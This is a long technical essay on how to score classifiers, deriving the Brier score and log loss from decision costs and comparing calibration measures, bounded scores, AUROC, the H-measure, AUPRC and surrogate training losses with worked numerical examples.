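Squared error may seem an arbitrary choice of penalty, but we can derive it from the costs of decisions. Imagine many banks that use the same probabilities but have different cost ratios, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each bank uses its cost ratio c as its threshold. If a legitimate payment has a reported probability of q, every bank with a cost ratio up to q flags it by mistake, at a cost of c. The average cost over all the banks is

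∫₀^q c dc = q²/2.

If the payment is fraudulent, every bank with a cost ratio above q misses it, at a cost of 1 − c, and the average cost is

∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

Both results are half the Brier score for that payment. Averaging over all payments gives

Brier score = 2 ∫₀^1 R(c) dc,

where R(c) is the regret at cost ratio c. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret, with every cost ratio counted equally. The theorem that Flores and colleagues state in their main text omits the factor of two, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, also find that half the squared error equals the uniform average. A simple check is to report 0.5 for every case. The Brier score is 0.25, and the average regret is 1/8 at any prevalence. The omission doesn't affect how models rank, but anyone converting a Brier score into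 money would be out by a factor of two.

Log loss follows from the same calculation if we weight each cost ratio by 1/(c(1 − c)). The integrals become

∫₀^q dc/(1 − c) = −log(1 − q) and ∫_q^1 dc/c = −log q.

This weight is 4 at a cost ratio of 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%, whereas the Brier score's weight is 2 everywhere. Banks that consider a missed fraud 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm therefore get the same total weight under log loss as banks that consider it 10 to 100 times as bad. The Brier score gives the first group 41% of its weight and the second only 8%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms the log loss formula numerically in a simulated betting game. It compares forecasts with an ideal "oracle" forecast, and the gap is 0.0891 bits per round whether computed from the log score or from the weighted decision costs.

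Flores and colleagues trace the general result through three works. Shuford, Albert and Massengill wrote proper scores as integrals in 1966, Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of exchange in 1971, and Schervish recognised in 1989 that the integral runs over decisions with different cost ratios. Any non-negative weights w(c) produce a proper score, because reporting the true probability p leads to the best decision at every cost ratio. Reporting q instead changes the decision only for cost ratios between p and q, and each changed decision adds |c − p| to the expected cost. If the weights are positive everywhere, any false report raises the expected cost, so the score is strictly proper. With the Brier score's weight of 2, the weighted increases add up to (q − p)², as before.

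Schervish also proved the converse, that apart from technical exceptions every proper score for two classes has such weights. Savage's version, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, present it, starts from a convex function φ and gives the score

φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q),

which is the height of the curve at the outcome above its tangent at the report. The weight on cost ratio c is the curvature φ″(c). The function t² gives the Brier score and a weight of 2, and t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) gives log loss and a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)).

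An auditor can therefore estimate a Brier score without seeing any probabilities. The decision at each cost ratio depends only on whether the probability reaches the threshold, so the auditor can draw a random threshold for each case, ask whether the probability reaches it, record the cost of the resulting decision and double the average. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) proves that such estimates are unbiased.

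Since the weights differ, two strictly proper scores can rank real forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their log loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. Log loss becomes infinite if even one event occurs that the forecaster gave zero probability. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that this treats such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". A forecast of exactly zero gives users no reason to take precautions, however bad the event would be, and log loss gives great weight to the users who would lose most. That weighting is reasonable for a power grid operator worried about extreme storms but excessive for someone deciding whether to watch for auroras.

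Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest plotting regret against the cost ratio, as a "Murphy curve", before choosing any weights. They double the regret so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score and the height at a cost ratio of 1/2 equals the error rate. A forecast whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better under every proper score. Forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dominated the Korean ones in this way, so choosing between those two doesn't require settling the argument about log loss.

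### Calibration and how to measure it

A calibrated model can still be useless. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns the same probability to every case. If that probability is the prevalence, the forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat. Useful probabilities must also differ between cases with different risks.

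The Brier score covers both requirements, and we can separate them. Group the cases by reported probability q, and let o be the share of positives in a group. By the same algebra as for a single case, the group's average Brier score is (q − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all cases gives

Brier score = mean of (q − o)² − mean of (o − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the prevalence π, and a higher value is better. The third, called uncertainty, depends only on the data. Reporting the prevalence for everyone makes the first two terms zero.

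The split is hard to use when nearly every case has its own score, as in Berrar's ten cases. Each group then holds one case with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so resolution is at its maximum and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by estimating the frequencies under the rule that they never fall as the score rises. An algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighbours that break the rule. For the ten cases, it assigns 0 to the lowest two, 1/3 to the next three, 2/3 to the three after that and 1 to the top two. These recalibrated values have a Brier score of 0.133. Miscalibration is the improvement from recalibrating, 0.192 − 0.133 = 0.059, and resolution is the improvement over reporting the prevalence, 0.25 − 0.133 = 0.117. The method needs no choice of groups, but ten cases are too few to justify estimated frequencies of exactly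 0 and 1.

The more popular expected calibration error does require the analyst to choose bins, which are groups of cases with similar scores. In each bin, the analyst takes the absolute difference between the average score and the share of positives. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by bin size. For the same ten cases, the result depends heavily on the number of bins.

| Bins, in order of score | Expected calibration error |
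|---|---|
| 1 bin of ten cases | 0.01 |
| 2 bins of five | 0.07 |
| 5 bins of two | 0.14 |
| 10 bins of one | 0.37 |

In a large bin, overestimates and underestimates cancel out. With one case per bin, the measure becomes the mean absolute error, which is improper. Larger samples reduce the problem, but an analyst still has to choose the bins, and papers that use different bins are not measuring the same quantity. The measure also does not measure resolution. Reporting the test set's prevalence for every case gives an error of zero, while the true probabilities usually give a small positive error because outcomes vary by chance.

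Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which shows observed frequency against predicted probability with confidence intervals, because a single number can't show where a model overestimates and where it underestimates. They also distinguish levels of calibration, the weakest of which requires only that the average prediction match the prevalence. ADNEX failed this, since the women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. The next level also requires the right spread of probabilities, measured by the calibration slope. The ideal slope is 1, and lower values mean that predictions are too extreme. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so its main fault was that its estimates were too low throughout. A plot can be used to check a stricter level, which requires, for example, that about 20% of the women with a predicted risk of 20% have cancer. Even then, the prediction could be too high for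 younger women and too low for older ones. Ruling that out for every combination of patient characteristics is practically impossible.

A good Brier score doesn't show that a model is calibrated either. In one of Hoessly's examples, two patients have true risks of 30% and 70%, and a model that reports exactly these has an expected score of 0.21. Two other patients have true risks of 20% and 80%, and a model reports about 44% and 100%. It overestimates both risks badly, but its expected score is also 0.21 because the second pair's outcomes are easier to predict.

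### Which cost ratios should count?

The Brier score gives equal weight to every cost ratio, including many that no doctor would consider. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes a disease that affects 20% of patients, kills if doctors miss it and responds to a mild treatment. A doctor who considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a needless treatment should treat any patient whose risk is at least 5%. One available test is sensitive and finds 95% of the sick but clears only 50% of the healthy. The other is specific and finds only 50% of the sick but clears 95% of the healthy. The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The third follows from the formula for regret, averaged evenly over cost ratios from 5% to 20%.

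| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average regret, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive one, and treating nobody has a better score than treating everyone, but a doctor facing this disease would reverse both rankings. Part of the gap between the tests arises because the calculation treats a test result as a probability of 0 or 1, which makes the Brier score equal to the error rate. When Assel and colleagues instead used the actual risk among patients with each result, the gap shrank, but the specific test still had the better score (0.117 against 0.139). They also compared two prediction models that ranked patients identically, one of which overestimated risk while the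 other underestimated it. The model that underestimated risk had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the model that overestimated it had the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%.

Assel and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the Brier score to decide which test or model to adopt. They don't reject it altogether, and use it themselves in the early stages of developing models. Flores and colleagues locate the fault in the averaging. Only 15% of the Brier score's weight falls on cost ratios between 5% and 20%, so the other 85% can outvote the doctors' actual preferences. They propose averaging regret over a plausible range from a to b only. The analyst moves every probability below a up to a and every probability above b down to b, an operation called clipping, and calculates

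average regret = [mean of (y − clip(q))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

The second mean is the score that perfect predictions would get after clipping. The published theorem again lacks the 2 in the denominator. With a = 0 and b = 1, the formula gives half the Brier score.

In the disease example, this bounded score ranks the sensitive test first and treating nobody last. Unlike net benefit at 5%, it ranks the specific test slightly above treating everyone. Treating everyone is better than the specific test for cost ratios below about 12% and worse above, so their order depends on the range of cost ratios. The reply therefore works for the tests. Flores and colleagues also report close agreement with net benefit at 5% for the prediction models, but this part of their reproduction looks faulty. They give a Brier score of 0.17 for the well-calibrated model and 0.15 for a model that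 underestimates risk. A strictly proper score can't favour the second model when both rank patients identically. Assel and colleagues report 0.139 and 0.154, which is the expected order.

Flores and colleagues also tried the bounded score on breast cancer data, using the disputed tamoxifen thresholds of 1.66% to 3% as the range. They altered one model's training to concentrate on a threshold of 2%. Its Brier score was much worse than the standard version's (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its bounded score was 18% better. A clinic should prefer the altered version if it uses the model only for tamoxifen decisions, but not if it also tells women their risk, because the bounded score is only semi-proper. For a woman whose true risk is 10%, any predicted risk above 3% scores equally well.

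Zhu and colleagues prefer weights that fade gradually. They use beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1, and choose one that peaks where most patients' cost ratios lie. Their Beta(2,8) curve peaks at 1/8 and puts about half its weight between 5% and 20%. Since its weight is positive everywhere, the score stays strictly proper. It also allows for differences between patients, such as younger ones who would accept surgery at a 10% risk and older ones who would wait until 20%. Flores and colleagues object that doctors can name a lowest and highest sensible threshold but can't easily say how spread out a beta distribution should be. This is a fair point about interviewing doctors, but a range with hard edges counts a threshold of 20% fully and one of 21% not at all, which no doctor believes is right.

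Assel and colleagues prefer to show net benefit across the range of thresholds without averaging it. But if the models' curves cross within that range, choosing a model still requires weighting the thresholds, and a bounded or weighted score makes the weighting explicit. Flores and colleagues argue that averaging regret makes more sense than averaging net benefit, whose unit changes with the threshold. By the formula linking the two, averaging net benefit weights regret by 1/(1 − c). This weight rises only from 1.05 to 1.25 between thresholds of 5% and 20%, so at low thresholds, averaging regret instead of net benefit will rarely change which model scores better.

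### A score for sequential diagnosis

With more than two classes, no simple set of elementary decisions generates every proper score, so an analyst who wants a score tied to a decision has to start from that decision. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) does this for a doctor who tests for diseases one at a time until a test is positive. Testing for disease k before disease j has an expected cost of c_k + (1 − p_k)c_j, where c is now the cost of a test. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that the doctor should test first for the disease with the higher ratio of probability to cost. The score is based on the expected cost of the needless tests that come before the right one, assuming that test costs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let r be the probability of the true disease divided by that of another disease. The other disease then adds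 (3 − 2r)/6 to the expected cost when r is at most 1, and 1/(6r²) when r is larger.

Log loss does not depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong diseases. Suppose two models both give the true disease 40%. The first gives two other diseases 30% each, and the second gives them 55% and 5%. Their log loss is identical, but the expected cost of needless tests is 0.19 for the first and 0.26 for the second, because the second model often leads the doctor to test for the wrong disease first. The new score reflects this difference and is still strictly proper.

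Flores, Deshpande and colleagues ranked 597 image classifiers by several measures and compared each ranking with one based on the simulated cost of diagnosis, using estimated prices such as $383.77 for a melanoma work-up and $75.15 for a benign lesion. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement on skin images was 0.86 for the new score, 0.84 for log loss, 0.77 for accuracy and 0.74 for macro F1. On retinal images it was 0.90 for the new score and 0.87 to 0.88 for the others. The new score's lead over log loss was larger when the researchers distorted the probabilities. After they made the models more or less confident at random, agreement was 0.82 for the new score against 0.65 for log loss on skin images, and 0.87 against 0.71 on retinal images. When they distorted only the probabilities of the wrong diseases, it was 0.75 against 0.19 on skin images but 0.87 against 0.84 on retinal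 images. Their simulated doctor followed the search rule from which they had derived the score, using tests that were always correct. The experiment therefore shows that evenly spread costs can substitute for more realistic prices, but it doesn't test whether real doctors search this way.

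## Scoring the order in which cases are ranked

A hospital with ten free intensive-care beds needs to know which ten patients are at greatest risk, but not how great each risk is. Only the order of a classifier's scores matters for this decision, and several popular measures depend on that order alone.

### Two curves from eight patients

Suppose a classifier scores eight patients, three of whom are sick. An analyst lowers the threshold one patient at a time, each time recalculating sensitivity, precision and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients at or above the threshold).

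| Threshold | Patient added | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | sick | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | healthy | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.70 | sick | 2/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | healthy | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.40 | healthy | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.30 | sick | 1 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.20 | healthy | 1 | 4/5 | 3/7 |
| 0.10 | healthy | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. *LxCIM* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) traces the name to the analysis of radar receivers in the Second World War. The curve starts at zero on both axes, rises by 1/3 for each sick patient and moves right by 1/5 for each healthy one. The area under it (AUROC) therefore consists of five columns of width 1/5 and heights 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, whose areas add up to 11/15, or 0.733.

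Counting pairs gives the same number without a curve. Three sick and five healthy patients make 15 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient with a score of 0.90 outscores all five healthy patients, the one with 0.70 outscores four, and the one with 0.30 outscores two, so the sick patient scores higher in 11 of the 15 pairs. AUROC is thus the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect order gives 1.

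The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for sensitivity. Analysts often estimate the area under it (AUPRC) by averaging the precision at each positive case, which here gives (1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3, or 0.722.

Prevalence affects AUPRC but not AUROC. If each healthy patient were replaced by ten with the same score, AUROC would still be 0.733, but AUPRC would fall to 0.42. A random order has an AUPRC close to the prevalence, so 0.42 would be a good result here, where 6% of patients would be sick, but a poor one if half were.

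### What the order leaves out

Dividing all eight scores by 100 preserves their order, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same. Brogueira and Figueiredo note that no order-preserving transformation affects a measure based on ranks. But the highest score is now 0.9%, so a doctor who treats patients with a risk of at least 1.66%, the lowest of the disputed tamoxifen thresholds, would go from treating all eight patients to treating none. The Brier score, however, rises from 0.225 to 0.370.

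In practice, a model can also rank cases worse than another but be better calibrated. In the breast cancer data that Flores and colleagues analysed, a logistic regression model had an AUROC of 0.606, while a model built from many decision trees had only 0.574. The tree model still had a marginally lower log loss (0.155 against 0.156), because its better calibration made up for its worse ranking.

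Ignoring calibration does no harm if the hospital will fill its beds in order of score whatever the scores are. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC for this kind of decision when the number of places isn't known in advance. A formula that Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives for screening programmes supports them. If the programme is equally likely to accept any share of the population, from nobody to everybody, the average sensitivity is

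π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC,

where π is the prevalence. The classifier with the higher AUROC then finds more of the sick on average. However, few hospitals have beds for 90% of their patients, and a classifier can owe its higher AUROC to parts of the curve that the hospital will never use. Such cases are common, because the ROC curves of competing classifiers usually cross. Hand cites a comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi on ten data sets, in which one classifier's curve lay above all the others throughout on only one data set. Some analysts therefore calculate a partial AUROC, which covers only the relevant part of the curve.

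### Hand's objection

Most decisions have no quota. A bank can flag as many payments as its error costs justify, and for such decisions the statistician David Hand considers AUROC incoherent. The calculation behind this claim is short if the scores are calibrated, so that a user with cost ratio c should use c as the threshold. Let f₁ and f₀ be the densities of the scores among positives and negatives, and let F₁(c) and F₀(c) be the shares of positives and negatives that score below c. The regret is

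R(c) = c(1 − π)(1 − F₀(c)) + (1 − c)πF₁(c).

Now average this regret over cost ratios that have the same distribution as the model's scores, with density g(s) = πf₁(s) + (1 − π)f₀(s). Because the scores are calibrated, s × g(s) = πf₁(s) and (1 − s) × g(s) = (1 − π)f₀(s). Substituting these gives

average regret = π(1 − π) ∫ [f₁(s)(1 − F₀(s)) + f₀(s)F₁(s)] ds.

The term f₁(s)(1 − F₀(s)) integrates to the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive. The term f₀(s)F₁(s) integrates to the same chance, counted from the negative's side. That chance is 1 − AUROC, so

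average regret = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

Ranking models by AUROC therefore amounts to ranking them by average regret, but each model's own scores determine which cost ratios enter its average. For example, suppose two calibrated models predict a disease that affects 20% of patients. Model A assigns a risk of 2% to half the patients and 38% to the other half. Model B assigns 5% to four fifths of the patients and 80% to the rest. Model B has the higher AUROC, at 0.875 against 0.781. The table shows both models' average regret under both sets of weights.

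| | Weights from A's scores (2% and 38%) | Weights from B's scores (5% and 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.070 | 0.028 |
| Model B | 0.028 | 0.040 |

AUROC compares the top-left value, 0.070, with the bottom-right value, 0.040. B is better if we apply the weights from A's scores to both models, and A is better if we apply the weights from B's scores to both. Neither set of weights reflects the harm that the disease or the treatment causes. A doctor with a cost ratio of 5% should choose A, whose regret at that ratio is 0.025, compared with 0.040 for B. A doctor with a cost ratio between 10% and 80% should choose B.

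Hand gives an example of two ROC curves with the same area, 0.75. One implies a weight of about 0.7 on equal error costs, and the other a weight of zero. He points out that the relative harm of two errors is a property of the problem, so it cannot depend on the choice of classifier.

His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights w(c) for every classifier:

H = 1 − ∫ R*(c)w(c) dc / ∫ R₀(c)w(c) dc.

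R*(c) is the regret at the best available threshold for cost ratio c, and R₀(c) is the regret from calling everyone positive or calling everyone negative, whichever is lower. H is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. Hand wants researchers to choose weights that suit their problem, but also to report H with a common default, w(c) = 6c(1 − c). This is the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs.

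With the default, H is 0.16 for Model A and 0.59 for Model B. The comparison is now consistent, but it still won't help the doctor with a cost ratio of 5%, because only about 3% of the default weight falls on cost ratios below 10%, where A is better. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, proposed a new default for unbalanced data that peaks where the cost ratio equals the prevalence. This is odd, because Hand had argued in 2009 that setting costs in inverse proportion to class size is almost certainly inappropriate. The new default spreads its weight around that cost ratio instead of putting it all there, but it still shifts when a disease becomes more common, even if its treatment stays the same.

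Hand also shows that the two measures can disagree on real data. He built two models to predict which bank customers would turn out to be bad risks, one using age, dependants and phone ownership and the other using home value and outgoings. The home-value model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models are close to useless, and he gives no margin of error for the 0.003 difference in H, so the example proves only that the two measures can rank models differently.

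Zhu and colleagues show that, for calibrated scores, H is in expectation a scaled version of their weighted Brier score. For other scores the two differ, because H assumes that users find the best threshold for their costs, however misleading the scores are. Dividing every score by 100, for example, leaves H unchanged.

### Flach's reply

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) consider that assumption about thresholds too optimistic, because many users have never seen a ROC curve and the best threshold on one sample may not be the best on the next. They also point out that the dispute is only about AUROC as a summary of classification errors. Nobody disputes its interpretation as the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, which doesn't depend on the model's scores in any troubling way.

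For that purpose they suggest a different average. Pick a case at random and use its score as the threshold, then draw the cost ratio separately, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the two error costs add up to 2, the expected loss is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

The distribution of cost ratios is now the same for every model, and the loss still falls linearly as AUROC rises. The cost ratio averages 1/2 whatever the threshold is, so it drops out, and the loss is the expected error rate at a randomly chosen threshold.

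If positives and negatives count equally, AUROC is likewise a rescaled average of balanced accuracy over all thresholds. The eight patients give nine possible thresholds, counting the one above every score, and the average balanced accuracy is 0.60. A perfect order would raise it only to 0.72, because most thresholds would still misclassify some patients.

The mathematics answers the charge of incoherence, but the formula describes users who set their thresholds without considering their costs at all. A bank that knows a missed fraud costs about as much as 20 false alarms would use that knowledge to set its threshold, so Hand's analysis describes it better. In a later paper, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) argue that analysts should first decide how users will set thresholds, given what those users will know about their costs, and then compare models by the expected loss that follows.

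Flach and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticise the H-measure's defaults. They show that H is a variant of the area under the cost curve, which Drummond and Holte described in 2006. H differs from that measure in using a Beta(2,2) distribution instead of a uniform one and in depending on prevalence. Hand himself calls the choice of Beta(2,2) arbitrary. He thinks H needs to depend on prevalence because the total cost of errors depends on how many cases of each class there are. Flach and colleagues prefer to combine prevalence and costs in a single quantity and average over that.

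### AUPRC and rare positives

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare, because it is based on precision, which is low when many of the flagged cases are false alarms. The fraud classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity illustrates their reasoning. Any ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.98, yet only 9% of the payments the classifier flags are fraudulent.

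McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that a high value is no objection to a measure used to compare models, since it could be high for every model and still rank them correctly. What matters is which improvements the measure rewards, and they prove three theorems about this.

Their starting point is a pair of formulas. For each positive case, take the false positive rate at a threshold equal to that case's score, and the share of all cases that score at least as high, which they call the firing rate. Then

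AUROC = 1 − mean of (false positive rate),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of (false positive rate / firing rate),

with both means taken over the positive cases. For the three sick patients in the example, the false positive rates are 0, 1/5 and 3/5, which average 4/15, and 1 − 4/15 is the AUROC of 0.733. AUROC therefore counts every false positive equally. AUPRC divides by the firing rate, which is small near the top of the list, so false positives with high scores count for more. Prevalence appears only as a constant that is the same for every model tested on the same data.

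The paper next considers individual mistakes, in which a negative case is ranked immediately above a positive one. The example has two. Swapping the patients with scores of 0.80 and 0.70 raises AUROC from 0.733 to 0.800, and so does swapping the patients with scores of 0.40 and 0.30. The first swap raises AUPRC from 0.722 to 0.833, but the second raises it only to 0.756. According to the second theorem, correcting any such mistake always raises AUROC by the same amount, while correcting one at a higher score always raises AUPRC more than correcting one at a lower score.

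The theorem that AUPRC gains more from correcting a mistake higher in the ranking is stated slightly too strongly. When a positive case moves up one place to position k, swapping with a negative, average precision rises by m/(k(k + 1)P), where m is the number of positives in the top k after the move and P is the total number of positives. Suppose a list has four negatives, then four positives, one negative and one positive. Swapping the fourth and fifth cases adds 0.010, while swapping the ninth and tenth adds 0.011. The theorem holds whenever precision doesn't increase further down the list, which is roughly the case for any useful ranking.

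The third theorem concerns two groups of people with different prevalences. If the model is calibrated for the group with fewer positives, then as that group's prevalence approaches zero, the probability approaches one that the correction that raises AUPRC most involves two members of the other group. A calibrated model gives low scores to a group in which the disease is rare, and corrections among low scores raise AUPRC only a little. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore improve the ranking of patients from the high-prevalence group and neglect the others.

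McDermott and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. The initial AUROC was about 0.85, both overall and in the high-prevalence group. In one version, at each of 50 steps, they corrected whichever mistake would most improve the chosen measure. In a more realistic version, at each of 25 steps, they tried 15 slight random shuffles of the ranking and kept the best, which could also make parts of the ranking worse. They ran each version on 20 sampled data sets. Optimising AUROC raised both groups' AUROCs together. Optimising AUPRC helped the high-prevalence group much more, and in the shuffling version the low-prevalence group's AUROC fell.

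The researchers controlled everything except the measure, so the measure must have caused the difference. But each group had only 200 people in the first version and 100 in the second. At a prevalence of 1%, that gives about two positives in the first version and one in the second, so the low-prevalence group's AUROC depended on where one or two people ranked.

They also trained models on four public data sets, on income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. To produce models that favoured different groups, they varied the weight training gave each group and tried 50 random settings for each weighting. They then checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC had a larger AUROC gap in favour of the high-prevalence group than models with a high overall AUROC. The results were mixed where the groups' prevalences were close, but AUPRC favoured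 the high-prevalence group more than AUROC did where they were further apart.

Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence (p = 0.002). That fits the theorem, though the eight comparisons come from four data sets and so are not independent. In all eight, the prevalences were much closer together than in the artificial data, where their ratio was five to one, and the effect was mild.

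AUPRC is still the right choice in some applications. McDermott and colleagues give the example of chemists searching a library of molecules for drug candidates. Only the most promising molecules go on to expensive experiments, so a false positive near the top wastes money, while a missed molecule matters less. There are also no groups to treat fairly. Search engines are similar. So is a fraud team that can investigate only the highest-scoring payments, although if the team knows it can check exactly 100 a day, precision among the top 100 is a more direct measure.

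They recommend AUROC for most other purposes, including early cancer screening, where a missed case is the more serious error, and comparisons with no particular application in mind. In such comparisons, they argue, nobody has a reason to value one correction over another. This makes AUROC neutral between pairs of cases, but not about misclassification costs, which is the neutrality Hand asks for. The recommendation for screening is also weaker than it looks, because mistakes at low scores should matter most in screening and AUROC gives them no more weight than any others. AUROC is still less unsuitable for screening than AUPRC. If the doctors can name a range of thresholds, net benefit over that range is closer to what they need.

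### Is AUROC to blame for its misuse?

The most sweeping criticism of AUROC concerns its use in public decisions, such as those based on predicting who will reoffend or drop out of school. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2023) argues that practices involving AUROC are often invalid and "may hide policy choices under the guise of technical development", as quoted in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* by Baker, Bosch and colleagues. By Baker and colleagues' account, the paper objects that AUROC can disagree with accuracy, does not account for calibration, becomes uncertain when one class is rare, and treats all thresholds as equally important. It also objects that officials take a fixed value of AUROC as proof that a model is good enough.

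Baker and colleagues accept that relying on a universal cut-off such as 0.7 is bad practice and that some thresholds matter more than others, but they deny that the remedy is to abandon AUROC. They argue that AUROC's disagreement with accuracy proves little, because accuracy is itself a poor standard. Some of the criticised reports used "accuracy" in its everyday sense, for a lay audience. Accuracy, like AUROC, ignores calibration, and a model can serve one group badly whichever measure its developers chose. For a user with a known range of thresholds, they suggest the partial AUROC alongside other measures.

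They are right that replacing AUROC with accuracy would make matters worse, but they base this partly on the false claim that no formula exists for the confidence interval of accuracy. Accuracy is a proportion, so the Wilson method gives an interval directly.

Their broader defence is that the same complaints apply to any measure. That is true of accuracy but not of net benefit, which an agency can't calculate without choosing a cost ratio. An agency that reports only an AUROC of 0.75 has not disclosed which errors it considers worse or where it will set the threshold.

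## Training on a substitute loss

Learning algorithms for classification rarely optimise the chosen measure directly. They minimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise. Whether a low surrogate loss leads to few errors depends on the shape of the loss and on which classifiers the algorithm can choose from.

### Why algorithms avoid counting errors

Small changes in a classifier's parameters mostly leave the error count unchanged, so an algorithm has no slope to follow towards the minimum. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, note that minimising such counts is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This is true even for linear rules, which multiply each fact about a case by a weight and add up the products to get a score. A convex surrogate avoids the difficulty for these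 rules. Their scores are linear in the weights, so if the loss is a convex function of the score, the average loss is convex in the weights and any point where it stops falling is a global minimum. Neural networks lose this guarantee because their scores aren't linear in the weights, but a smooth surrogate still gives their training algorithm a slope to follow.

### Four losses and the scores that minimise them

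Here the label y is 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, and the classifier predicts positive when its score s is above zero. The margin, m = y × s, is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size is the score's distance from the threshold. The common surrogate losses depend only on the margin.

Suppose a case is positive with probability η. A loss φ then has the expected value

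ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

For the exponential loss, φ(m) = e^(−m), the slope of this expression is −ηe^(−s) + (1 − η)e^s. It is zero when e^(2s) = η/(1 − η), so the best score is half the logarithm of the odds. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), the expected loss between s = −1 and s = 1 is the straight line 1 − (2η − 1)s, so the best score lies at one end of that interval. The table gives the results for four losses, with two numerical examples.

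| Loss | φ(m) | Familiar use | Best score | η = 5% | η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | Support vector machines | 1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | Logistic regression | log(η/(1 − η)) | −2.94 | −1.39 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | AdaBoost | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | −1.47 | −0.69 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | Least squares | 2η − 1 | −0.90 | −0.60 |

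All four best scores have the right sign, but they differ in what else they show. A bank that considers a missed fraud ten times as bad as a false alarm wants to flag payments with at least a 9% chance of fraud. With the logistic loss, it can lower the threshold from 0 to log(1/10), or −2.30, which separates the 5% payment from the 20% one. Both payments score −1 under the hinge loss, so no threshold can separate them.

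These losses are the earlier measures of probabilities in another notation. If a classifier reports a probability q and its score is log(q/(1 − q)), the logistic loss equals the log loss. If its score is 2q − 1, the squared loss is four times the Brier score, and the hinge loss is twice the absolute error, which is improper and pushes every report to 0 or 1.

A bank can still use the hinge loss if, during training, it multiplies the loss on positive cases by 1 − c and the loss on negative cases by c, where c is its cost ratio. The best score then changes sign at η = c instead of 1/2. But if the bank's costs change, it has to retrain the model.

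### Which losses lead to the best classifier

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, giving a case a score of the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than giving it the best score. This is a property of the loss, distinct from the calibration of probabilities. They prove that if a surrogate loss has this property, any sequence of rules whose expected surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error rate. They also prove that if the loss lacks the property, this fails for some populations.

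They show that a convex loss has the property exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The slope of the expected loss at a score of zero is (2η − 1)φ′(0), so when η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, raising the score from zero lowers the expected loss. By convexity, every negative score is then worse than zero. The hinge loss passes this test because its only kink is at a margin of 1 and its slope at zero is −1.

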